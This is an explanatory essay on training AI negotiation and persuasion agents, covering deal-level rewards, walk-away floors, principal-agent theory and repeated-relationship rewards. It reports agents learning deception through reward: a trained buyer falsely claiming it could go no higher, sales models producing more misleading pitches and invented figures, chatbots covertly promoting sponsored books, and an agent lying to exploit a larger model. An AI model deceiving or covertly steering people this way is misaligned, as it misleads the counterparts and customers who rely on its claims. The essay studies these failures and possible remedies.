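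A tougher practice partner fixed much of this without any change to the reward. The selfish agent that practised against another selfish agent learned that stubbornness could leave it with nothing. It made more concessions and found more trades, and people earned more against it than against the fair agents. A deal-level reward can therefore teach compromise if the practice partner is willing to refuse, but only as much compromise as it takes to reach a deal.

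These were small models that predate today's chatbots, but a recent agent can also learn to beat one particular opponent. On a set of Amazon products, the main agent in *The Art of Saying No* captured 80% of the surplus from the model it had trained against but 1% from GPT-5.4. An untrained GPT-5.4 buyer captured 27% from that same seller. Tabacof and Joglekar trained one small seller at ten times their standard learning rate, and its gains came mainly against a buyer from the same model family as its practice partners. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate". These problems didn't show in its overall score, which had risen.

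### Signing deals that should have failed

The opposite failure is to agree too readily. Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to hold out for good terms by imitating negotiations between copies of a stronger model. They then practised against GPT-4.1 using reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined points for valid, consistent moves with the agent's share of the surplus.

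Suppose a supplier whose costs are 100 agrees to sell for 90. It loses 10, but its surplus score is 0, the same as if it had walked away. When no profitable deal is possible, refusing and selling at a loss therefore earn the same reward, provided the attempts are otherwise well formed. If all the attempts that the training algorithm compares earn the same reward, it has nothing to learn from. In other negotiations, closing a deal usually earns something and leaving earns nothing, so the agent learns to close. The reward doesn't correct it when it also closes in negotiations where no profitable deal is possible.

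The smaller model showed this pattern as a seller. Before training, it sold at a loss in 4% of the negotiations where no profitable deal was possible. Imitation training cut this rate to 0.5% or less. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini, an opponent the model hadn't practised with. The larger model's rate stayed at or below 0.25% after both stages. The explanation is convincing, but the direct evidence of loss-making deals comes only from the smaller model as a seller.

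Reinforcement learning also undid much of what the models had learned about holding out for better terms. Against GPT-4.1, the larger seller closed 49% of feasible deals after imitation and 99% after reinforcement learning, while its share of the surplus fell back to 40%, about where it had started. This made sense under the reward, because closing 99% of deals at a 40% share averages 0.40, and an agent that closes 49% would need an 81% share to match it. The reward can't be the only cause of the smaller buyer's results, though. Its share fell by half, from 40.8% to 20.4%, while its reported deal rate stayed at 69.8%, and an agent maximising this reward wouldn't give up surplus without closing more deals.

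Bergemann and colleagues propose explicitly penalizing deals beyond the agent's limit. Liu and colleagues' results suggest this works. Their buyer broke its budget in 10.35% of negotiations before training and in 0.10% after training with a penalty of −1.

A penalty for failing to agree has the opposite effect. Tabacof and Joglekar's seller earns less from no deal than from the worst possible contract, so it should accept any contract rather than leave. That makes sense in their environment, where the seller has no alternative, but the same agent would serve a principal badly if another customer were waiting.

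### Paying an agent to walk away

Negotiation courses teach people to refuse any deal worse than their best alternative to an agreement (BATNA). *The Art of Saying No* turns this into a reward for tasks in which two sides divide several items. If the agent gets at least 40% of its best possible result, its reward is that fraction. A worse deal earns −0.5, and walking away earns 0. A deal worth 30% of the best result would therefore earn 0.3 under a plain surplus reward and −0.5 under this one.

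Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model learned from the same tasks, one with the floor and one with the plain reward. On the books, hats and balls task, the plain version closed 90% of negotiations and averaged 55% of its best result in those deals. The version with the floor closed 78% and averaged 70%. Whether this is a big improvement depends on what a failed negotiation is worth:

| Value of the fallback, as a share of the best result | Plain reward | Reward with floor |
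|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 55% |
| 40% | 54% | 63% |

The two versions also perform almost equally on a campsite task and a job-offer task when the fallback is worthless. The floor is therefore most useful to a principal with a good alternative. But the agent applies the same 40% floor to every negotiation, so it isn't really a BATNA. A buyer should refuse more deals if it has a good quote from another supplier, and accept almost anything if its factory will stop tomorrow. *Iterative Policy Optimization* uses the agent's own BATNA as the limit but doesn't penalise deals below it. A better reward could combine that limit with the penalty.

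The largest improvement came on the Amazon products, where the floor didn't apply. The plain version captured 47% of the surplus there, and the other version captured 80%. *The Art of Saying No* suggests that a willingness to walk away carried over from the other tasks. That is possible, but each reward had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

A floor protects the principal from its own agent, but the counterpart may still get only the least it will accept, and a stronger agent may be better at finding that minimum.

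### How a hard bargainer develops

Liu and colleagues tracked their buyer's behaviour through 60 rounds of training, with 512 negotiations in each. They divide its development into four phases.

In the first phase, which lasted roughly 12 rounds, the buyer's opening offers dropped sharply. Between rounds 12 and 20, negotiations dragged on and the deal rate reached its lowest point. The average reward stopped rising because many zero rewards offset a few excellent deals. Between rounds 20 and 30, slightly higher opening offers brought sellers back. In the last 30 rounds, the buyer lowered its opening offers again, but this time about 90% of feasible negotiations still ended in a deal. Liu and colleagues attribute this to better persuasion.

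This persuasion can involve false claims. In one example, the trained buyer got the cosmetics product for $30 by telling the seller "I can go no higher", although its budget was $56. In its private notes, it called the offer "a strong pressure point". The untrained model had truthfully told the seller that $56 was its maximum.

The reward depends on the price, so training reinforces a message that lowers the price whether or not the message is true. Lewis and colleagues saw something similar in 2017, when their agents feigned interest in worthless items so they could "concede" them later. These agents had learned the trick by trying to score points, whereas LyingAgent's programmers designed it. Agents trained to sell face similar pressure to make false claims about a product.

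Many people would consider a false "best offer" a normal part of haggling. One transcript can't show how often the trained buyer makes one, and Liu and colleagues didn't count false statements. In a single negotiation, the buyer isn't penalized for the bluff, because the seller never learns the buyer's budget. But a regular supplier might later see the same buyer pay $50 elsewhere, and would then have good reason to ignore its next "best offer".

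The trained buyer also bargained hard when Liu and colleagues told the seller to beg for a better price. It earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4, though it closed fewer deals. The researchers describe this as resistance to manipulation, which is useful when the begging is a tactic. But the reward gives the agent no reason to treat a supplier in real financial trouble any differently, even if forcing down that supplier's price puts the next delivery at risk.

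Harm to the counterpart isn't inevitable. In Tabacof and Joglekar's experiments with their two largest models at the standard learning rate, the buyers' losses equalled 88% and 93% of the trained sellers' gains, so training mostly moved value from one side to the other. When they tripled the learning rate and trained for fewer steps, the figures fell to 55% and 48%, and the two sides' combined result improved. Both setups used the same reward, which counted money taken from the buyer the same as money gained through a better trade, so it didn't determine which kind of agent would emerge.

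### What people learn from harsh agents

Harsh agents may also change how people negotiate afterwards. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell et al., 2020) reports three studies of the tactics people are willing to endorse. The first two linked bad negotiating experiences with greater approval of deception. In the third, people negotiated with agents designed to give them a bad experience, and afterwards they were more willing to endorse deceptive tactics.

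This third study is the most persuasive because the researchers created the bad experience rather than relying on people's histories. But it measured which tactics people approved of, and someone who approves of a bluff may not use one.

If the effect carries over into behaviour, a supplier's sales manager who has faced a harsh agent may become less candid with every buyer. This would harm other buyers as well as the firm that deployed the agent. Even a reward that counted all of the firm's future deals with that supplier would leave out the harm to those other buyers.

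### Why the unmeasured part suffers

Economists have a general explanation for these failures. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who divides effort between tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Paying for a measured task makes the worker do more of it and, if the tasks compete for time or attention, less of the unmeasured ones.

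Take a human buyer who works on both prices and supplier goodwill, and whose employer can measure only prices. If the buyer doesn't mind risk, the model gives the best rate of pay for work on prices as

pay rate = value of price work − (value of goodwill work × goodwill work displaced)

Each value is what one more hour of that work is worth to the employer, and the displaced work is the hours of goodwill work lost for each extra hour spent on prices. Suppose an hour on prices is worth 10, an hour on goodwill is worth 8, and each hour on prices displaces half an hour on goodwill. The best rate is 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6. If an hour on goodwill is worth 20, the best rate is 0, and the employer should pay a fixed salary. A fixed salary works because the model assumes that people do some of the unmeasured work willingly.

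Getting a good price and building a relationship can also support each other. A buyer who asks what the supplier needs may win both a better price and goodwill, so rewarding a good price encourages both. This fits the MIT tournament, where warmth helped agents to reach deals. Deal-level rewards therefore don't always damage relationships. They do so when they encourage behaviour that improves the price but weakens the relationship, such as bluffing about a budget.

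Ian Larkin's *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014) describes a human example at a large software vendor. The vendor's commission rate rose steeply with the amount a salesperson sold in a quarter, so the same deal could earn the salesperson much more in one quarter than in another. Salespeople timed their deals to earn more commission, and gave customers larger discounts to sign in the quarter that suited them. Larkin estimated that the resulting mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8% of its revenue.

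This benefited the customers and harmed the principal. In that respect, the salespeople resemble the agents that learned to close deals on poor terms more than Liu and colleagues' hard-bargaining buyer. The salespeople and those agents were both rewarded for closing deals, with too little weight given to what the principal gave up.

Holmström and Milgrom's remedy of weaker incentives doesn't transfer directly to AI agents. An employer can halve a commission and expect less pressure on customers. But Bergemann and colleagues' training method divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of the group's rewards. Halving every reward halves both numbers, which leaves the training almost unchanged. Reducing the weight on price therefore matters only if the reward also includes something else.

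A penalty for moving too far from the original model is the nearest equivalent to a weaker incentive, and it may preserve some of that model's courtesy and candour. But the distance a model has moved does not reliably show whether its behaviour has deteriorated. Of the sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained at higher learning rates, the one that had moved furthest passed all four checks, which covered deal rates, formatting, length and transcripts. The seller that kept writing "I appreciate" had moved less but failed three of the checks.

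## Does the same happen with AI agents trained to persuade or sell?

A supplier haggling with a buyer's agent knows roughly what the agent is trying to achieve, but someone who asks a chatbot which book to buy may not know that the shop has instructed it to push certain titles. Success in persuasion is also measured more crudely than in bargaining, by a single sale, donation or change of opinion rather than by comparing terms with a reservation value. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An agent rewarded for sales receives the same reward whichever method it uses to make the sale.

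### Training a seller on simulated shoppers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract likes. In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for an electronics product based on its Amazon description. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 shoppers with different biographies, who read both pitches and chose one. El and Zou kept the pitch that most shoppers preferred and trained the model to imitate it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the shoppers' comments. El and Zou always instructed the model to stay true to the product description.

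The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for unfair or deceptive claims.

| Model | Trained on | Choices won against untrained version | Misleading pitches, before | Misleading pitches, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Preferred pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
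| Qwen | Preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Preferred pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou summarise this as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it found exactly the same rate before and after training. After training, Qwen's pitches were misleading more often, but its sales barely increased.

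The evidence is stronger in some other tests. When El and Zou described the shoppers by age, income and education instead of by biography, misleading pitches increased for both models under both methods, with the largest rise from 2.44% to 3.58%. On social media, the share of Qwen's posts with invented numbers rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while it won 57.5% of the contests for likes. Llama also won more likes after training, but its invented numbers became rarer. In elections, training raised the models' vote share by 2.4 to 4.9 points. Invented numbers became more common with the first audience but not, on average, with the second.

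The gain in sales carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's descriptions in 520 of 925 choices. Using the 55.9% figure, a seller with such a model wins about six more sales per 100 shoppers, while about 0.3 more shoppers see a misleading pitch. The seller would have to lose around 18 later sales for each of those extra shoppers to cancel out the gain, or around six on the worst figures from the second audience. However, the seller wins those sales from a rival with an untrained model. If both train their models, they may share the customers much as before but make more misleading claims, which is the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn about.

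In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A real customer could check this when the case arrived, and feedback collected after delivery might penalize the claim. The simulated shoppers never received anything, so the model could not be penalized this way during training. El and Zou also expect real users to catch some fabrications from their own knowledge.

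### More claims, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI models changed people's political views. Nearly 77,000 UK adults rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement again.

The researchers tried two ways to make open models more persuasive. In the first, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply will move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The table also compares two versions of GPT-4o, which differ in the general training OpenAI gave them.

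| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26, within chance | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Selecting for persuasion thus made the models slightly less accurate. The much larger drop in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o is harder to interpret, because OpenAI hasn't said what it changed and may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive.

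The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. A prompt that asked for facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one that told the model to be as persuasive as it could. When the newer GPT-4o was asked for facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

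This differs from the bluff by Liu and colleagues' trained buyer, which used a false statement about its budget to put pressure on the seller. Accuracy is more like the unmeasured task in Holmström and Milgrom's model, except that a developer may be able to restore it without losing many sales. That should be possible if false claims are a by-product of making many claims and there are enough true claims to make.

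In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the theories. Giving a sales agent the same instruction would probably do little harm to a seller with a good product, but it would rightly reduce sales of a bad one.

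### What AI persuaders can do in 2026

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with professional persuaders and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The models wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and reply length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

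An earlier study by the same group, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that changes in opinion can be poor predictors of changes in behaviour. The new experiments therefore included a test with real money. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6p per person and the AI by 21.3p.

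Covert persuasion can be much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of these large effects outside experiments, perhaps partly because people can avoid open persuasion by ending the conversation.

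In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book, after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. With a search engine that listed sponsored titles first, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did, and 40.7% still did when the chatbot was also instructed to hide the promotion. The chatbot steered people partly by adding caveats to other books or describing them flatly. It rarely made things up, so a check for false claims would miss most of this steering.

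A "Sponsored" label and a warning reduced the 61.2% only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clearer disclosure may have a larger effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures, including one that showed the chatbot's actual instructions, and found that revealing the chatbot's intent made it less persuasive.

### From a misleading pitch to a lost customer

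A reward for persuasion damages a relationship only if customers realise that the agent misled them, mind enough to act on it, and have future business to withhold. El and Zou's experiment ended when the shopper chose a pitch. Other experiments ran longer, but mostly used models that were instructed to persuade rather than trained to do so.

| Study | First result | Measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|
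| El and Zou | Choice between two pitches | Nothing |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Change of opinion | Opinion a month later |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Change of opinion, or donation | Ratings of the persuader; opinion or a new donation months later |
| Salvi and colleagues | Choice of book | Satisfaction; whether people still wanted the book after learning of the promotion |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Trust in AI; belief after a correction |

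Most people don't notice the false claims or the bias. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the fundraisers. Only 22.3% of the shoppers who used the openly promotional chatbot noticed any bias.

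An agent can make a better impression by misleading people. In a study by Costello and colleagues, a model encouraged some people to believe a conspiracy theory and argued against one with others. The first group rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI. This may be because hearing a theory supported is more pleasant than hearing it criticized. The result contradicts the idea that deception reliably lowers trust, at least before people learn of it.

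Salvi and colleagues tested what happens when people learn which books were promoted to them. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the choice again. Among people who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had wanted it changed their minds. The share hardly changed in the search-engine group. People who had already seen "Sponsored" labels reacted as strongly as the rest, which suggests that labels do little to protect a shop from customers' later regret.

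This is the most direct evidence of regret, but the explanation presented the study as one about AI manipulation, and real shoppers would rarely get such a full explanation. Giving up a book also doesn't mean that someone would stop using the shop. The experiment lasted one session, so nobody had to decide whether to use the chatbot again.

The donation experiment comes closer to repeat business. About four and a half months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and again asked how much they would donate. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's large initial advantage hadn't produced regular donors, but the AI hadn't detectably put people off giving either. A charity that depends on repeat giving would therefore greatly overestimate the value of the conversation if it counted only the first donation.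 The AI's effect on political opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months.

Evidence that regret leads to lost business has to come from research without AI persuaders, such as the experiment in which a retailer's customers bought less after seeing a price cut. Customers who discover that a shop's chatbot misled them may well do the same, but this is an extrapolation. It is most plausible for goods that people can check and buy again, such as phone cases, and least plausible when people can never test the chatbot's claims.

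### When the customer is another agent

El and Zou point out that if people send agents to shop for them, a seller trained on simulated shoppers will have practised on something close to its real customers. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such agents influence each other. The researchers work for Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses and so has a commercial interest in persuading firms that agents need careful controls.

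In one set of tests, a seller's agent tried to talk a buyer's agent out of its preferred product, for example from a BMW to a Tesla. Adding images made commercial persuasion about 17% more effective. In another set, the researchers placed one or two persuaders in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents. A single persuader could shift a whole network, because the agents it convinced repeated its argument. Agents admitted changing their minds in fewer than 0.2% of messages, although separate checks showed that their choices had changed.

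A principal who reads its agent's messages may therefore not find out that a seller persuaded the agent. Someone who asked for one car and ended up with another might blame their own assistant and go back to the same dealer. Because arguments spread between agents, a complaint about a dealer could also spread quickly, but Venkit and colleagues tested persuasion in general, not reputations.

The car negotiations covered ten terms, including price, warranty and delivery date. More than 70% of the time, agents given information about the other side's priorities could identify what it cared about, but they rarely used this to trade concessions. Sellers gave away the models and colours that buyers wanted while barely moving the price. When sellers knew the buyer's priorities, they got worse results, and failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. Training an agent to ask considerate questions may therefore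 achieve little unless it also learns to use the answers.

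## How can a reward count the deals that come later?

A trainer who wants an agent to consider whether a supplier will come back can reward the agent's total earnings from that supplier, instead of scoring each deal separately. This relationship-level reward still counts only money, so it requires no judgement about manners or feelings. Its result depends on how likely the supplier is to return and how easily the buyer could replace that supplier.

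### The value of a supplier who may return

Suppose a buyer orders one delivery each quarter and gains u from this quarter's deal. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next quarter's deal counts compared with this one. It allows for impatience and for the chance that the buyer will stop needing the part. The supplier returns next quarter with probability p. If it doesn't, the buyer starts again with someone else, and W is the value of that new start, including all the deals that follow it. The value of dealing with the supplier, V, is then

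V = u + d(pV + (1 − p)W)

V appears on both sides because a supplier who returns puts the buyer back in the position it is in now. Solving for V gives

V = (u + d(1 − p)W) / (1 − dp)

In the delivery example, the buyer's only alternative is to pay 200, which gains it nothing, so W = 0. Suppose 60% of suppliers return after hard terms and 95% after fair ones.

| | Hard terms (price 130) | Fair terms (price 145) |
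|---|---|---|
| Gain per deal | 70 | 55 |
| Chance that the supplier returns | 60% | 95% |
| Average number of deals | 2.5 | 20 |
| V when d = 0.9 | 152 | 379 |
| V when d = 0.45 | 96 | 96 |
| V when d = 0.3 | 85 | 77 |

Hard terms are better for the buyer only if it values next quarter's deal less than about 45% as much as this one. Few firms are that impatient, so fair terms look clearly better.

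The return rates are only an illustration, and small differences in them can change which terms are better. With d at 0.9, hard terms would be the better choice if 91% of suppliers came back after them. The buyer therefore needs to know whether hard bargaining drives away one supplier in twenty or one in three. The buyer would have to follow roughly 430 suppliers on each set of terms to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between return rates of 95% and 90%.

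### When the buyer can replace the supplier

If the buyer can always find an equally good supplier at no cost, W equals V and the formula simplifies to V = u + dV, or V = u/(1 − d). The chance of return no longer matters, because the buyer loses nothing when a supplier leaves. With d at 0.9, hard terms are worth 700 and fair terms 550, and hard terms are worth more at any other discount factor too.

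Usually a new supplier costs something to find, check and try out. If that cost is c, then W = V − c, and

V = (u − d(1 − p)c) / (1 − d)

Fair terms now win when the replacement cost exceeds 15/(0.9 × 0.35), or about 48, which is roughly three times the 15 the buyer gives up on price each quarter. The replacement cost may be lower than that for a buyer of office chairs, but it will be much higher for a factory that has to test a new part for months.

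The same formula puts a price on goodwill. If one more point of goodwill raises the chance that the supplier returns next quarter, its value to the buyer is

value of one point = d × (rise in p) × (V − W)

Suppose a point raises the chance of return by two percentage points. If the terms are fair and no replacement is available, the point is worth 0.9 × 0.02 × 379, or about 7. If a replacement costs 48, the point is worth less than 1. These values cover the part of ERRO that comes from repeat business. Goodwill that makes a supplier work harder or speak more frankly would also raise u.

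### Why repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation

So far the supplier has returned or left at a fixed rate, as if by chance, but in practice it also compares its options. *Building an Equilibrium* (Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues, 2021), a study of how buyers and sellers build trust, describes a relational contract as an informal understanding that no court could enforce but that both parties have an interest in keeping.

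Suppose the buyer pays 145 and the supplier promises to hold capacity for rush orders, which costs it 10 a quarter. The supplier earns 35 a quarter if it keeps the promise and 45 if it doesn't. A buyer who discovers a broken promise leaves for good, and the supplier then earns 30 a quarter from another customer. Breaking the promise gains the supplier 10 once and loses it 5 in every later quarter. With d at 0.9, those losses are worth 5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 45 today, which is more than the 10 it gains, so the supplier does better to keep the promise. At a price of 130, keeping the promise would earn it only 20 a quarter, less than the 30 it could earn from the other customer, so the arrangement would not last.

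The two sides may never reach the good arrangement, even when both would profit from it. A buyer who expects broken promises has no reason to pay 145, and a supplier who expects to be paid 130 has no reason to hold capacity. Each is responding sensibly to the other, so the distrust can last indefinitely. A known final deal also makes promises harder to sustain, because the supplier has nothing to lose by breaking its promise in the last quarter. That leaves less to protect in the quarter before, and so on back to the start. Equalist took advantage of this in the last of its three deals with people.

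Promises can also fail because the two sides understood them differently. Gibbons and colleagues call this the clarity problem, and studied it with pairs of buyers and sellers who traded repeatedly until a random stopping point. The participants knew the game would change but not how, and could write a non-binding agreement before they began. Pairs who had agreed on a broad principle earned more after the change than pairs who had agreed on a narrow rule. The pairs with a principle were no more likely to share an understanding of what it required, but they were more willing to follow it.

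That was a correlation, so the researchers encouraged other pairs to write down principles. More of these pairs settled on the efficient level of quality straight after the change. But some buyers paid less than their sellers expected, the pairs fell into conflict, and long-run earnings didn't improve. A reward that covers future deals can make a promise worth keeping, but the two sides may still disagree about what was promised.

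Two AI agents can run into a similar problem even if their principals have chosen identical rules. Suppose each agent must leave the buyer 20% of what the delivery is worth. The seller's agent values the delivery at 200 and asks for 160. The buyer's agent values it at 180, so it can't pay more than 144, and there is no deal. Xie (2026) derives this result in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* and then examines what happens when such agents meet repeatedly.

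### Relationship capital between two agents

Xie starts from two field experiments. In one, personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. In the other, the retail experiment on price cuts, customers who had recently paid more placed 14.8% fewer orders afterwards. A pricing agent that tailors prices to what each customer will pay could therefore raise a seller's profit at first but lose it later orders.

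The model represents the state of a relationship by a number called distance, which starts at 1. The seller's profit on each sale is divided by this number. With the values Xie uses in one numerical example, distance changes like this:

next distance = 1 + 0.78 × (distance − 1) + 1.5 × (price − buyer's limit)

The last term applies only if the price is above the limit and the buyer can tell who made the offer. If a seller asks for 1 more than the limit, the distance rises from 1 to 2.5, and the next sale earns 40% of its normal profit. After a quarter of restraint, the distance falls to 2.17, and the relationship continues to recover slowly. The offer increases the distance even if the buyer refuses it, because the buyer has seen how the seller would like to behave. The distance stands for extra searching, refusals and switching, so the buyer's agent doesn't need to have feelings for this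 to apply.

In each period, the seller can ask a moderate price that any buyer would accept, or a high one that only the keenest would. It chooses the moderate price when this protects at least as much future profit as it gives up today. A patient seller therefore asks the moderate price, an impatient one asks the high price, and a moderately patient one decides based on how good the relationship already is. The seller should show more restraint with frequent customers, because the same offence affects more future sales. This fits the retail experiment, where the most valuable customers reacted most strongly.

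Restraint that depends on future profit disappears if the seller can come back under a new name. This is the seller's version of W = V, because a fresh identity makes starting again as good as carrying on. A firm that gives its agents a new account for every negotiation would remove the reason for restraint, no matter how far into the future its reward counted profits. Xie also points out that better customer data helps an agent trained only on its current margin to overcharge more accurately, not to hold back. The paper is purely mathematical, so it shows what follows from these assumptions but not how large the effects are among real agents.

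### Giving credit for distant results

Training an agent on a whole relationship is harder than writing down the relationship's value. V is an average over many possible futures, but each training attempt produces only one. Even if the agent offers fair terms every quarter, about 23% of the suppliers in the example leave within five deals, while 13% stay for more than forty. When the algorithm compares the totals from two attempts, luck can easily matter more than what the agent did. Each total also covers hundreds of messages, and only one of them may have annoyed the supplier.

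One remedy is to compare attempts that share the same random events. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) did this in a repeated bargaining game. Agents averaged 41.3 points a round with the shared events, but learning stalled at 27.0 without them.

Another remedy is to estimate the value of the remaining deals as soon as each deal ends, and reward the agent with u plus the discounted estimate. The agent then gets feedback at once, but the feedback is only as accurate as the estimate. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of making such estimates. In its games, ten parties with fifteen goals make binding promises, two parties at a time, and receive points only at the end.

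The short-sighted estimate valued a position as if the negotiation stopped there. The optimistic estimate valued it as if good outcomes would happen anyway, so a promise's value depended mainly on the harm it might add. The pessimistic estimate valued it as if other parties would carry out any credible threat, so securing progress early scored better. The table shows the parties' combined gain or loss in points, compared with not negotiating, in games where their interests mostly clashed.

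| Kind of game | Short-sighted | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad outcomes balanced | 14.5 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Mostly bad outcomes, with traps | −12.8 | 11.6 | −196.6 |
| Mostly good outcomes | 46.9 | −260.5 | 53.7 |

The traps were offers that looked attractive but led to large losses later, and the short-sighted estimate rated them too highly. Yet it did best in the balanced games, where the two estimates that looked ahead led to worse results than no negotiation. Two methods that learned from experience did no better, ending about 45 points below no negotiation. Benac and colleagues studied one long negotiation with simple programs, not years of dealings between language models. Still, a trainer who adds a forecast of future deals to a reward should check the forecast first, because a bad one can do more harm than ignoring the future.

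### When the partner is learning too

A reward that covers every round with the same partner can still produce greedy agents. Piche and colleagues trained several open language models in three repeated games, rewarding each agent for its own total over all the rounds, and every model ended up greedy.

In the game with the most talking, two players divide coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, and then each proposes a split without seeing the other's. Both players see the hands and proposals before the next round, so they can spot a lie and respond to it. Over many rounds, both do best by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more. Agents trained in the ordinary way told the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins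 for themselves.

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. It adjusts the agent to how the partner behaves now, without allowing for how the partner will change in response. A method called advantage alignment adds this missing effect to the credit that each action receives:

credit = own gain now + β × d × (partner's gain now) × (own past gains)

Here a gain is how much better someone did than in comparable attempts. Recent rounds count more towards past gains, and β sets the weight of the extra term. Suppose β is 1 and d is 0.9, and a buyer makes a concession that leaves it 3 below its average and the supplier 5 above. If earlier rounds left the buyer 2 above average, the credit is −3 + 0.9 × 5 × 2 = 6, so training makes the concession more likely. If they left it 2 below average, the credit is −3 − 9 = −12, so training makes it less likely.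 The agent learns to be generous after doing well and to hold back after doing badly. A partner that is also learning then learns that it does better by treating the agent well.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training and with a reward for the two sides' combined points. The table gives average points per round in the coin game.

| Reward or method | Against a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
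|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both sides' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Rewarding an agent for both sides' points gave the best results with cooperative partners and the worst with hostile ones. Advantage alignment gave up some of the gains with cooperative partners but avoided most of the losses to hostile ones. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against an advantage-alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. A new agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, instead learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about which hand beat which.

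The method isn't yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model family failed. The trained agents also took somewhat more than their share from partners who always cooperated, so a supplier who never pushed back might do badly. The formula also requires the partner's gains during training, which a trainer can get from a simulated supplier, but a real supplier won't disclose its profit on every order.

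### A year of running a business

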